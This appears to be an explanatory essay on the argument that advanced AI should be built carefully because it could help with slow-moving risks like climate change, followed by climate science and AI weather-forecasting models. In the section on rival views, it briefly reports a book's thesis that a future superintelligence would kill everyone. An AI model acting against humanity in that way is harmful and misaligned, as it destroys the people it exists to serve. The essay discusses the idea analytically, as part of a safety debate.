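# Could advanced AI help with slow-moving risks such as climate change? The case for building it carefully rather than not at all

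## The argument, where it came from and the terms it uses

A slow-moving risk is a danger whose harm builds up over decades. Climate change is the usual example, and antibiotic resistance, the spread of bacteria that common drugs no longer kill, is another. Some philosophers, science writers and heads of technology companies think that more capable artificial intelligence (AI) would help people foresee such dangers and find solutions to them. On one version of this view, that help is a reason to keep developing AI, carefully, even though AI is itself dangerous. Some opponents want to stop the development of more capable AI, others want to speed it up, and others expect it to do little about climate change.

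Few people state the whole argument in one place. In numbered steps it runs:

1. Some serious dangers build up slowly, and the harm grows while people leave them alone.
2. More capable AI would speed up the prediction of such dangers and the search for solutions.
3. AI itself carries a risk of catastrophe.
4. Safety work can lower that risk, if developers give it time.
5. So people should build AI carefully, rather than never or at full speed.

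Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. Suppose AI reduced the damage from climate change by a few per cent, but the best safety work still left a one-in-ten chance that AI would kill everyone. All four premises would be true, yet building AI would be a terrible idea. The conclusion therefore also requires a judgment that AI's benefits, for slow-moving risks and elsewhere, outweigh the danger that remains after the safety work. It requires a judgment about timing too, because the slow-moving risks keep growing while developers work on safety.

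### The terms

The word "catastrophe" in premise 3 covers a wide range of disasters, and the risk of the most extreme kind is called an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, describes this as a risk where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A disaster can kill millions of people without doing permanent damage of this kind, so people who agree that climate change is very serious can still disagree about whether it is an existential risk.

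A state risk is a danger that adds up for as long as things stay as they are. If a house's faulty wiring has a 1 per cent chance of starting a fire in any year in which it has not already done so, the chance of a fire over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, a little under 10 per cent. Over thirty years it is about 26 per cent. The yearly figure of 1 per cent is called a hazard rate. A step risk, or transition risk, is a danger that comes from making a change. An electrician who opens up the mains to fix the wiring could start a fire, and the chance of that depends on how well the electrician works and hardly at all on whether the job happens this year or next.

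*State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives an asteroid strike as the standard example of a state risk. Unless people can deflect it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, so there is some reason to deal with the danger soon. A step risk gives no such general reason for haste or delay, and the entry offers AI as perhaps the clearest example. Climate change is only roughly a state risk. It gets worse while the world stays in its present condition, but the danger in a given year rises as emissions accumulate, whereas the yearly danger from asteroids is more or less fixed.

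The argument for building advanced AI carefully resembles the case for having a good electrician fix faulty wiring reasonably soon. The harm from leaving the wiring alone grows over time, while skill can reduce the danger of fixing it.

Much of the work of building AI carefully is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A route planner fails at this in a small way when a driver asks for the shortest way home and it sends them down a farm track, following the literal request rather than what the driver wanted. Safety work also includes testing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards, but premise 4 depends most on alignment.

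The term "AI" also covers several kinds of system. Specialised AI is trained for one kind of task, such as identifying birds from their songs. General AI can do most kinds of intellectual work, often acting on its own over many steps, as when someone asks it to plan a holiday and book the trains. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". These distinctions matter because the premises may refer to different kinds of AI. Fears of extinction (premise 3) mainly concern general AI and superintelligence, whereas many of the climate uses that people cite in support of premise 2 involve specialised AI. If specialised systems could deliver most of the benefit, the argument would give little reason to build general AI or superintelligence.

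### From philosophy to company policy

Bostrom's 2003 paper estimates what the world loses when advanced technology arrives late. It mentions AI only in passing and is not about climate change. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds roughly 10¹³ stars. If about 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. Dividing that number by the seconds in a century, roughly one lifetime, gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay in settling those stars.

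Bostrom concludes from this that safety matters far more than speed, although the argument at first looks like a case for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

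That result depends on an impersonal view, which judges a choice by all its effects, including those on people who may never exist. Bostrom also considers the person-affecting view, which judges a choice by what it does for people who exist now. On that view, sudden extinction would cost each of the six billion people then alive about 40 years of life on average, a huge disaster but of the same broad order as poverty or disease. There is also some chance that people now living could survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology, and Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put that chance below about 1 per cent. Anyone who dies of old age before the technology arrives would miss those benefits. Someone who cares only about people alive now therefore has a reason to want faster progress, but on the impersonal view that reason is far outweighed. In 2026 Bostrom returned to this conflict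 and explicitly modelled how long to wait.

Taken literally, the figure of ten million years would justify a very long halt as easily as the careful development this argument supports. It cannot justify a permanent halt, because never acquiring advanced technology would permanently limit humanity's potential, which is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

Five years later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) applied this kind of thinking directly to AI in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. The chapter is mainly a warning, but Yudkowsky also asks in which order the world should want dangerous technologies to arrive, and compares AI with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). He thought safe AI would help people manage nanotechnology, but could not see how nanotechnology would make AI safer, so he wanted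 safe AI to come first. His argument already contains premise 2, applied to nanotechnology rather than climate change. He was also sceptical of bans. He reasoned that a small group can speed up a good technology and a large majority can slow down a bad one, but that halting a technology tends to require everybody, which he considered impossible.

The distinction between state and step risks seems to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), although the EA Forum entry notes a few earlier mentions. Chapter 14 contains the argument in close to its present form. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence would deal with many other existential risks, including accidents with new technologies, because it would make fewer mistakes than people do and be better at seeing when precautions are needed. He therefore prefers that superintelligence arrive before advanced nanotechnology and similar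 inventions.

Bostrom considered the natural risks that superintelligence would remove "comparatively small over the relevant timescales", so he did not conclude that the world should rush. *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading group on his book, explains that he judges the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. This is a large part of why he thinks fast progress in computer hardware is undesirable on the whole. Anyone who uses his distinction to argue that climate change makes AI urgent must therefore hold either that the slow dangers are greater than he supposed, or that harm well short of extinction should count for a good deal in the decision. The second position is reasonable, but it departs from Bostrom's original argument.

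By 2023 climate change had become central to the argument. In November of that year 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. *Why AI is worth the risk*, by Roger Highfield, science director of the Science Museum Group, is probably the plainest popular version of the argument. Highfield expected the summit to discuss regulation rather than a ban because of the good AI could do, notably against climate change and the loss of species. His evidence is a list of specialised AI tools, including ones that identify birds and frogs in forest recordings, spot poachers from drones, and predict deaths from heart disease in heatwaves. The main concern at the summit was "frontier AI", the most capable systems of the day, so the benefits he listed came largely from different systems than the most serious dangers on the agenda.

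Company leaders make larger claims, and Noah Gordon collects several of them in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wondered in January 2025 whether AI might deliver the "perfect battery". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts his hopes in clean energy, lab-grown meat and removing carbon from the air. The investor Reid Hoffman mentions fusion power. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, thinks AI could improve the science of cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. These are hopes about particular inventions, and they may not come true.

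Jensen Huang's claim is vaguer. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most advanced AI runs on, and he has linked the company's products to climate change for years. In 2024, according to DeSmog's *Nvidia CEO Praises Trump Energy Chief* (2025), he warned that "climate disasters are now normal". In September 2026 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that the world would certainly use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, but that it had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy. He said that anyone who wants to turn the corner on climate change should "lean into AI". Asked which energy source would do the job, he named several, including solar, nuclear and hydro, without choosing one.

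Huang sells chips, which is a reason to be cautious about his forecast but does not refute it. Gordon, a critic, grants that optimists like Huang are not necessarily dishonest and that nobody can fully explain an invention that does not exist yet. He also points to a team of economists under Nicholas Stern at the London School of Economics, who have no such stake and see real promise in AI for weather forecasting and for more efficient wind and solar power.

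These statements all support premise 2, but none of them contains the whole argument. The people who made them hold very different views on premises 3 and 4. Amodei takes the danger seriously enough to have written in favour of pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Huang does not believe in the danger, at least in its extreme form.

### Where the rivals part company

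Huang makes the simplest case for full speed because he rejects premise 3. He called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in July 2026 in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), and repeated the point that September in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*. However, Cristian Dina (2026), in *Don't ship the product*, reports that Huang also told Klein that laboratories unable to control their models should not release them, and that he backed auditors. So he accepts that AI can be a faulty product but denies that it threatens the species. It is also possible to accept all four premises and still favor full speed. Someone who holds the person-affecting view can agree that AI is dangerous and that safety work helps, but give more weight to the people who would die during the wait.

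Supporters of a halt, meaning a stop to the development of more capable AI for a long time or indefinitely, reject premise 4. Yudkowsky, whose position has changed since 2008, is now the best known of them. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Steven Adler's review summarizes the book's thesis as the claim that a superintelligence would have reason to kill everyone, would be able to, and so would do it. Adler stresses that the book is about a future superintelligence built with methods like today's, not about present systems. Supporters of this thesis can still accept that AI could help with the climate. They object that safety work will not be ready in the time developers are likely to allow for it. There may be little practical difference between a developer willing to wait thirty years and a supporter of a thirty-year halt. The main disagreement is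 about how long safety work will take and who would actually wait.

Doubts that superintelligence is near weaken both premise 2 and premise 3. If progress levels off, superintelligence will not kill anyone, as Adler remarks of the book's central argument, but it will not invent the perfect battery either. That would leave useful specialised tools with ordinary hazards, and the argument would become a familiar question about regulating technology. These doubts have become harder to defend as systems have improved. Even Gordon, a critic of the industry, writes that AI now outperforms people on some of the hardest tests anyone has devised, and he does not rule out astonishing breakthroughs well before mid-century.

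Gordon objects that climate change is a political problem, which challenges the part of premise 2 about solutions. The philosopher Nicholas Agar made the same point in 2023 in Project Syndicate's *Is AI a Climate Game-Changer?*, a collection of short opinions. Agar argued that if AI amplifies what people already do, it will amplify obstruction too. His example is Koch Industries, an American conglomerate that used lobbying and climate denial to delay the closure of old power plants, and profited from the delay. Such a firm could use AI for the same purposes. New Labor Forum's *Will the data center boom make the climate go bust* (2026) contains a similar criticism of the Democratic Party and mainstream environmental groups in the United States for treating climate change as a problem that new technology alone can solve. Gordon also worries that competition may make even a well-meaning AI company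 afraid to slow its research, which also bears on premise 4.

The political objection is strong against anyone who thinks that inventing a technology is the same as getting results from it. It is weaker against a modest version of premise 2, which claims only that a cheaper battery makes the political fight easier to win. It also doesn't settle whether to build AI, since there may be other reasons to do so. But if Agar and Gordon are right, climate change is a much weaker reason to build it than Huang supposes.

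## How climate change builds up over decades

Climate change fits premise 1, that some dangers grow when left alone, mainly because carbon dioxide (CO2) stays in the air for so long. Plants, soils and the sea absorb roughly half of what people emit each year, and the rest leaves the air very slowly. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, estimated that 15 to 40 per cent of the CO2 emitted up to 2100 would still be in the air more than a thousand years later.

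The air therefore works a bit like a bath with the tap running and the plughole half blocked, so turning the tap down slightly doesn't lower the water. In *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, the Global Carbon Project, an international team that adds up the world's emissions each year, expects fossil fuels to release 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026. That is 0.4 per cent less than in 2025, because of more solar and wind power and the Iran conflict, which has cut oil use. Yet the concentration of CO2 in the air is still rising and will reach 427.7 parts per million this year, 54 per cent above its pre-industrial level. Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that total CO2 emissions, which include those from deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use, will rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, more than in any previous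 year.

### From tonnes to degrees

The link between emissions and temperature is surprisingly simple:

warming = warming per tonne × total CO2 ever emitted

Climate scientists call warming per tonne the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions, or TCRE. The IPCC's best estimate, from 2021, is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. ("Likely" is the IPCC's term for a chance of at least two in three.)

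This year's emissions add about 0.02 °C of warming (0.45 × 43.3 ÷ 1,000), with a range of 0.01 to 0.03 °C. Five such years add about 0.1 °C, which matches the figure in the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest emissions report, according to the summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

The formula also gives a rough estimate of future warming. If people went on emitting 43.3 billion tonnes a year for the 74 years until 2100, they would add about 3,200 billion tonnes, enough to warm the world by about another 1.4 °C. The world is already roughly 1.4 °C warmer than before industrialisation, so the total would be about 2.8 °C. Scientists still know the warming per tonne only roughly, and the extra warming would be 0.9 °C at the low end of the IPCC's range and 2.0 °C at the high end.

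Warming rises in a nearly straight line with total CO2 emissions because two effects cancel almost exactly over the range of emissions that matters this century. Each extra tonne of CO2 traps a little less heat than the one before, because the gas already in the air absorbs much of the radiation that the new gas could. But as the sea warms and takes up carbon, it absorbs a smaller share of each later tonne, leaving more in the air.

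Other gases don't fit the formula well. Methane warms the planet strongly but breaks down in about 12 years, so steady emissions keep the temperature raised without pushing it higher. Cutting methane therefore cools the planet fairly quickly, while cutting CO2 only prevents further warming. UNEP's emissions total, which counts these other gases as equivalent amounts of CO2, is larger, at 58.4 billion tonnes for 2025, give or take 5.5 billion.

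### Oceans, ice and power plants

The sea has absorbed around 90 per cent of the extra heat that greenhouse gases have trapped, and it warms slowly. How much further the surface warms depends on future emissions, although people often assume that a lot of warming is already "in the pipeline" whatever anyone does. If people emitted just enough CO2 to keep its concentration at today's level, the surface would go on warming for centuries as the sea caught up. If they stopped emitting CO2 altogether, land and sea would slowly absorb some of it from the air, and the resulting cooling would roughly offset the delayed warming. The IPCC expects the temperature to change by less than 0.3 °C, in either direction, in the decades after CO2 emissions reach zero.

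Seas keep rising long after the surface temperature has settled, because ice sheets go on melting and deep water goes on expanding. The IPCC estimates, with low confidence, that seas will rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5 °C, and by 2 to 6 metres at 2 °C. Even a rise of 5 to 10 centimetres, projected by 2050, would be enough to double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific, according to Health Policy Watch's coverage of a UNEP report on the consequences of passing 1.5 °C.

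The other big commitment comes from long-lived infrastructure. A coal plant typically runs for about 40 years and many buildings stand for longer, so a plant that opened in 2026 could still be burning coal in the 2060s. In 2022 the IPCC estimated that the world's existing fossil fuel infrastructure would emit 660 billion tonnes of CO2 if owners ran it for its usual lifetime. Plants then being planned brought the total to 850 billion. By the formula, that would cause nearly 0.4 °C of further warming. The Global Carbon Project estimates that people can emit only 150 billion tonnes more, less than four years' worth at current rates, before warming reaches 1.5 °C.

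People can cancel this commitment, unlike the rise of the seas. Owners can close a power plant early, but they lose money by doing so and often resist, as in Agar's example of a conglomerate lobbying to keep old plants open. A better technology does not cut emissions much in the year of its invention, because most of the old equipment is still running and somebody has to pay to replace it.

### Where things stand

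UNEP's October 2026 report concludes that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5 °C, the limit that countries agreed to aim for in the 2015 Paris Agreement. According to Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026), current policies could lead to 2.8 °C of warming this century, with more after 2100. If every country kept its pledges and continued with similar efforts, the figure would be 2.6 °C. Both projections are higher than in last year's report, partly because the United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement and partly because researchers have revised their estimates of past emissions.

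On the best path UNEP still considers possible, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century and then fall, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. Emissions of all greenhouse gases would have to drop by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035, compared with 2025. The new pledges, submitted by about two thirds of countries, would cut them by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035.

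Because countries delayed, they now have to cut emissions faster for a worse result. If they had started in 2019, cuts of 5.0 per cent a year would have kept warming within 0.1 °C of the 1.5 °C limit. Starting from 2025, they need cuts of 5.7 per cent a year for a path that overshoots the limit by two or three times as much.

That path also requires people to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century and store it permanently. New forests already remove a useful amount, though only about half of what permanent deforestation releases. According to the Global Carbon Project, newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil fuel emissions each year, or about 2 million tonnes. At that rate, removing 320 billion tonnes would take more than 140,000 years. The need for cheap carbon removal may be easier to demonstrate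 than the need for any other invention that technology leaders hope AI will deliver.

Nearly 200 countries met in Antalya, Türkiye, for COP31, the annual UN climate conference, which ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without an overall agreement. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama and others rejected the proposed text, the Antalya Pact, as an inadequate response to the crisis (allAfrica, 2026). The main dispute was over fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on money for poorer countries.

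Countries at the conference agreed on 36 agenda items, including climate finance and adaptation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But Chatterjee and Kung note that the items that failed included the programme for cutting emissions faster, which now passes automatically to next year's agenda. None of the disagreements they describe was about the science or a missing technology, which supports Gordon's view that climate change is largely a political problem.

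### Tipping points

Warming builds up gradually, but it can push parts of the climate system past a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going even if the warming that started it stops. Greenland's ice sheet is about three kilometres thick at its highest, and its surface is cold partly because it is so high up. As the surface melts, it sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. The feedback in the Atlantic is different and involves salt. Currents carry salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and draws more salty water after it. Fresh meltwater dilutes the salt, so less water sinks, and the current weakens and brings less salt north.

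The most widely used estimates of the thresholds come from *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, a review by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022). The table shows these estimates alongside the IPCC's statements of confidence.

| System | Warming at which it may tip: best estimate (range) | Time for the change to play out | How confident the IPCC is |
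|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C (1.0–2.0) | About 10 years | Very high confidence that more than 99 per cent of reefs are lost at 2 °C |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3.0) | About 10,000 years | Limited evidence of near-total loss if warming stays at 2–3 °C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1.0–3.0) | About 2,000 years | The same as for Greenland |
| Permafrost (abrupt local thaw) | 1.5 °C (1.0–2.3) | About 200 years | High confidence that thaw releases carbon, low confidence in how much and when |
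| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2.0–6.0) | About 100 years | Low confidence that deforestation and warming make a shift to a dry state this century more likely |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C (1.4–8.0) | About 50 years | Medium confidence that it will not collapse abruptly before 2100 |

The ranges matter at least as much as the best estimates. For the Atlantic circulation, the lower end is about today's level of warming, and the upper end is far beyond anything UNEP projects for this century. Scientists' views of this risk may also be shifting. In October 2024, 44 climate scientists warned the Nordic Council of Ministers in an open letter that earlier assessments had greatly underestimated the danger of a collapse. There is much less doubt about coral. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by about 160 scientists, concluded that warm-water reefs are already passing their threshold.

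The word "abrupt" can also mislead, because some of the changes it describes take thousands of years. Coral reefs can die within a decade, and the Atlantic circulation could fail within a human lifetime, which would cool much of northern Europe and shift rainfall in the tropics. Ice sheets respond much more slowly. The world might cross Greenland's threshold in a particular decade without anyone noticing, and so become committed to a rise in sea level that would mostly come thousands of years later.

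Tipping points also break the neat proportion between emissions and harm. An extra 0.02 °C usually does a small amount of extra damage, but there is some chance that it takes a system past its threshold, and that chance tends to rise as the planet warms. The time spent at a high temperature counts as well. An ice sheet responds slowly enough that it might survive a few decades above its threshold if the world then cooled, whereas a reef would not. This is why UNEP wants countries to keep the overshoot short as well as small, and it is a reason for acting early that the formula alone would miss. (Whether any of this could end civilisation is a separate question.)

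### What slowness gives, and what it hides

Warming of 0.02 °C a year leaves time to learn. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of the Paris Agreement, and growth in greenhouse gas emissions has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to about 0.8 per cent since. Cities can raise their sea walls in stages as estimates of sea-level rise improve. Losing a single year is rarely decisive, which limits the harm to the climate that a short delay to any one technology, including AI, could cause.

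People get very little feedback on whether they are doing enough. This year's 0.4 per cent fall in fossil fuel emissions is about 150 million tonnes, which by the formula avoids less than a ten-thousandth of a degree of warming. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, can shift the global temperature by more than a thousand times as much. Nobody can therefore tell from temperature readings whether last year's climate policy worked, and governments have to rely on models and on counting tonnes of emissions.

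They also have to act well before the harm is visible. By the time a rising sea threatens a particular town, the emissions responsible may be decades old, and cutting emissions then will do little for that town. They must likewise act before the climate reaches a tipping point, but no one knows exactly where that point is. Better estimates of it would be valuable, even though they would not cut emissions themselves.

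## How AI models predict weather and climate

Scientists estimate tipping points, and most other things about the future climate, with computer simulations much like those used for daily weather forecasts. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and stores a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for each one. The equations of motion, which are Newton's laws applied to air on a spinning planet, then give the change in each box over the next few minutes, based on conditions in that box and its neighbours. The computer updates all the boxes and repeats the calculation for the next step. In GFDL-CM4, an American climate model, the boxes are about 100 kilometres wide and sit in 33 layers, for a total of about 1.8 million boxes.

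Smaller boxes would give a more detailed picture, but halving their width gives the computer roughly eight times as much work. There are four times as many boxes, and the model must take time steps about half as long to stay stable.

A typical fair-weather cloud is only about a kilometre across, so even a much finer grid would miss it. Modellers instead use an approximation (a "parametrisation") to estimate, from a box's average temperature and humidity, how much cloud it contains and how that cloud affects sunlight, heat and rain. They treat turbulence and thunderstorms similarly. Low clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and high ones trap heat, so disagreement about clouds is one of the main reasons estimates of warming per tonne vary so much. Conventional models can project large changes that have never happened before, as The Star's *AI ‘scientists’ help human ones answer urgent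 climate questions* (2026) explains, but they handle small-scale processes like cloud formation badly.

A weather forecast starts from the best available estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Small errors in that estimate grow within days, so forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points. This set of runs is called an ensemble, and the spread of its results shows how confident forecasters can be. A climate projection estimates how often it will rain in Leeds in the 2070s, given a certain amount of CO2 in the air, rather than whether it will rain there on 4 March 2070. Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day that far ahead, but it is possible to work out how the averages change when the amount of CO2 changes.

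### Forecasters that learn from past weather

Learned weather forecasters replace the equations with a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. The network typically takes in the world's weather now and six hours ago, and predicts the weather six hours from now. During training, it makes a short forecast from some moment in the past, and a program compares the forecast with what really happened and adjusts the numbers to shrink the error. The program repeats this over decades of past weather. To forecast ten days ahead, the model makes forty six-hour forecasts in a row, using each one as input for the next.

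Most developers train their models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 uses a conventional, physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations, so even a purely learned forecasting model trained on it depends partly on physics.

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which uses this method, beat the ECMWF's best single forecast on most measures in 2023. But its forecasts were blurry because DeepMind had trained it to minimise the squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 30 °C or 40 °C, the best forecast by that measure is 35 °C, even though the high will not be 35 °C. GenCast, published a year later, instead produces many separate forecasts, some near 30 °C and some near 40 °C in this example, as a conventional ensemble does.

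Their successors, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones, are now in regular use. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, Nature, August 2026) describes the cyclone version. It predicts 84 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, on a grid of about 28 kilometres for up to 15 days ahead. It produces varied forecasts by making small random changes to the network itself at each step.

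Hurricanes posed a special problem because their strongest winds blow in a narrow ring that a 28-kilometre grid smooths out. A model trained only on gridded weather data would underestimate their strength, so the team also trained it on a database of nearly 5,000 past storms, compiled by experts. The database is only about 10 megabytes, roughly a two-millionth of the size of the global weather data, but the model learned from it how a storm's real strength relates to the weather around it.

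A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). That is about ten times faster than GenCast and, in Alet and colleagues' words, "orders of magnitude" faster than a conventional model. The company ran 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and now runs 1,000, which helps with rare events. If a storm has a 1 per cent chance of suddenly strengthening, 50 forecasts may easily miss it, but about ten of 1,000 should show it.

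Forecasts can take more computing time outside Google. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) used more than 6,000 hours on high-end Nvidia chips to run GenCast and a rival, FourCastNet 3, on 125 past storms, making 50 forecasts per storm with each model. Each forecast took about half an hour on one chip, which is still little computing compared with a forecast run on a supercomputer.

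None of these figures includes training the model or working out the initial state of the atmosphere. WeatherNext Cyclones gets that initial state from the ECMWF, which combines millions of observations with a conventional model. AI forecasts of this kind therefore still depend on the weather centre. That dependence may be weakening, since *WeatherNext 3*, a newer Google DeepMind model, also takes in the latest satellite data directly. It gives hourly forecasts, with surface conditions on a grid of about 11 kilometres.

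### The hurricane results

Alet and colleagues tested their model on storms from 2023 and 2024 that it had not trained on. Five days ahead, its average forecast put a storm 230 kilometres from where it actually went, compared with 370 kilometres for the ECMWF's ensemble and 335 for GenCast. The new model was as accurate at five days as the ECMWF's was at a little under four. Alet told Hunt (2026), in Google's own interview series *Ask a Scientist*, that forecasts had previously improved by about one day per decade.

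It also did better on wind speed, which earlier AI models predicted poorly. Its error at three days was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, an American hurricane model with a far finer grid. Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, remains hard to predict. One score divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. The best result on it rose from just under 0.3 to 0.5, which still means one miss or false alarm for every correct warning.

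Independent tests of storm tracks gave similar results. Chalumeau and colleagues, who work mostly at the French research institute Inria and the insurer AXA, examined a close relative of the cyclone model that lacked the extra training on storm records. It predicted the location better than the ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could score in 2025. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, which suggests that training on the small storm database accounted for much of the improvement in wind forecasts in the Nature paper. The ECMWF's own AI model has the same weakness. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix it.

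The US National Hurricane Center began using the Google model in its official forecasts in 2025. Google says the model helped the centre predict that October that Hurricane Melissa would grow from a Category 1 storm into a Category 5 before hitting Jamaica. Forecasters outside the company are also impressed. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. The Google model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

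Comparisons over a whole season are better evidence than a single storm. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026), from a hurricane specialist's newsletter, compares the model with the centre's official forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The AI model's track forecasts were up to 30 per cent better at five days, and it has led at most time ranges for two seasons running. On wind speed it only matched the official forecast, and a blend of several models that corrects for their known biases did better than either. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre who co-authored the Nature paper, but other people can check the forecasts against where the storms went.

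Part of the gap in accuracy is deliberate, because human forecasters accept a slightly larger error to give officials who are deciding whether to evacuate a coast a steady forecast. Lowry points out that computer models can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, as the Google model did at first with Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii. Human forecasters adjust gradually. The old and new models also work well together. Alet and colleagues found that adding their model to the centre's usual blend improved track forecasts by 28 per cent on average and wind speed forecasts by 6 per cent.

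### Hybrids and climate emulators

Google's NeuralGCM keeps the equations of motion and learns only the parts that conventional models approximate, so its neural network doesn't have to learn known physics from examples. The model starts with the state of the atmosphere and the temperature of the sea. The equations calculate how the air moves, the network adds the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes, and together they produce the next state of the atmosphere. Training adjusts the network until the whole system matches past weather. The model also calculates rainfall from the amount of water entering and leaving each column of air, so it can't produce rain without a source of water (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, *AIMIP Phase 1*, 2026).

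A climate emulator is a model trained to reproduce the output of a climate simulation using a fraction of the computing power. Researchers also use the word for similar models that learn from ERA5, such as ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. ACE2 uses sea-surface temperatures and the global CO2 level to predict temperature, humidity, wind, rainfall and the flow of radiation in six-hour steps. It has run for a thousand simulated years without breaking down, according to *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which compares several emulators. Early AI weather models had trouble staying stable for even a few months.

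ACE2 needs sea temperature as an input, so it can't predict global warming by itself. Coupled emulators add a learned ocean model that exchanges heat and moisture with the learned atmosphere model. *SamudrACE* (2025) describes one that combines ACE2 with an ocean emulator called Samudra. It can simulate centuries and produces a realistic El Niño, which requires the sea and air to affect each other. But its developers trained it on a simulation of the pre-industrial climate with constant greenhouse gases, so its training data contain no global warming. Another version of ACE2, called ACE2-SOM, was trained on simulations at several fixed levels of CO2, with a simplified ocean.

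Emulators run hundreds of times faster than conventional models, according to *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026). A research group with enough computing time for ten conventional simulations of a possible future could run thousands with an emulator, and get much better estimates of rare floods or heatwaves. It could also explore how close the climate is to a tipping point, provided that the original model gets the tipping point right. If the Atlantic circulation is too stable in the original model, for example, it will also be too stable in the emulator.

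### Storms and heat outside the training data

Extreme weather matters most to the people who have to prepare for it, but learned models have the fewest examples of it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how this shortage affects forecasts. They trained several versions of a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, and for one version they removed every moment when a major hurricane (Category 3 to 5) existed anywhere in the world. They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

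The version trained without major hurricanes failed to forecast them, although it was about as good as the others at ordinary weather. Its training data included plenty of weak storms, but it could not extrapolate from them to strong ones. Versions trained without major hurricanes from only one ocean did better, because they could apply what they had learned from storms elsewhere. GraphCast seems to have done the same when it forecast Dubai's April 2024 rainstorm eight days ahead, even though the storm far exceeded anything in its training data for the region. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* attributes such successes to learning from similar storms in other parts of the world.

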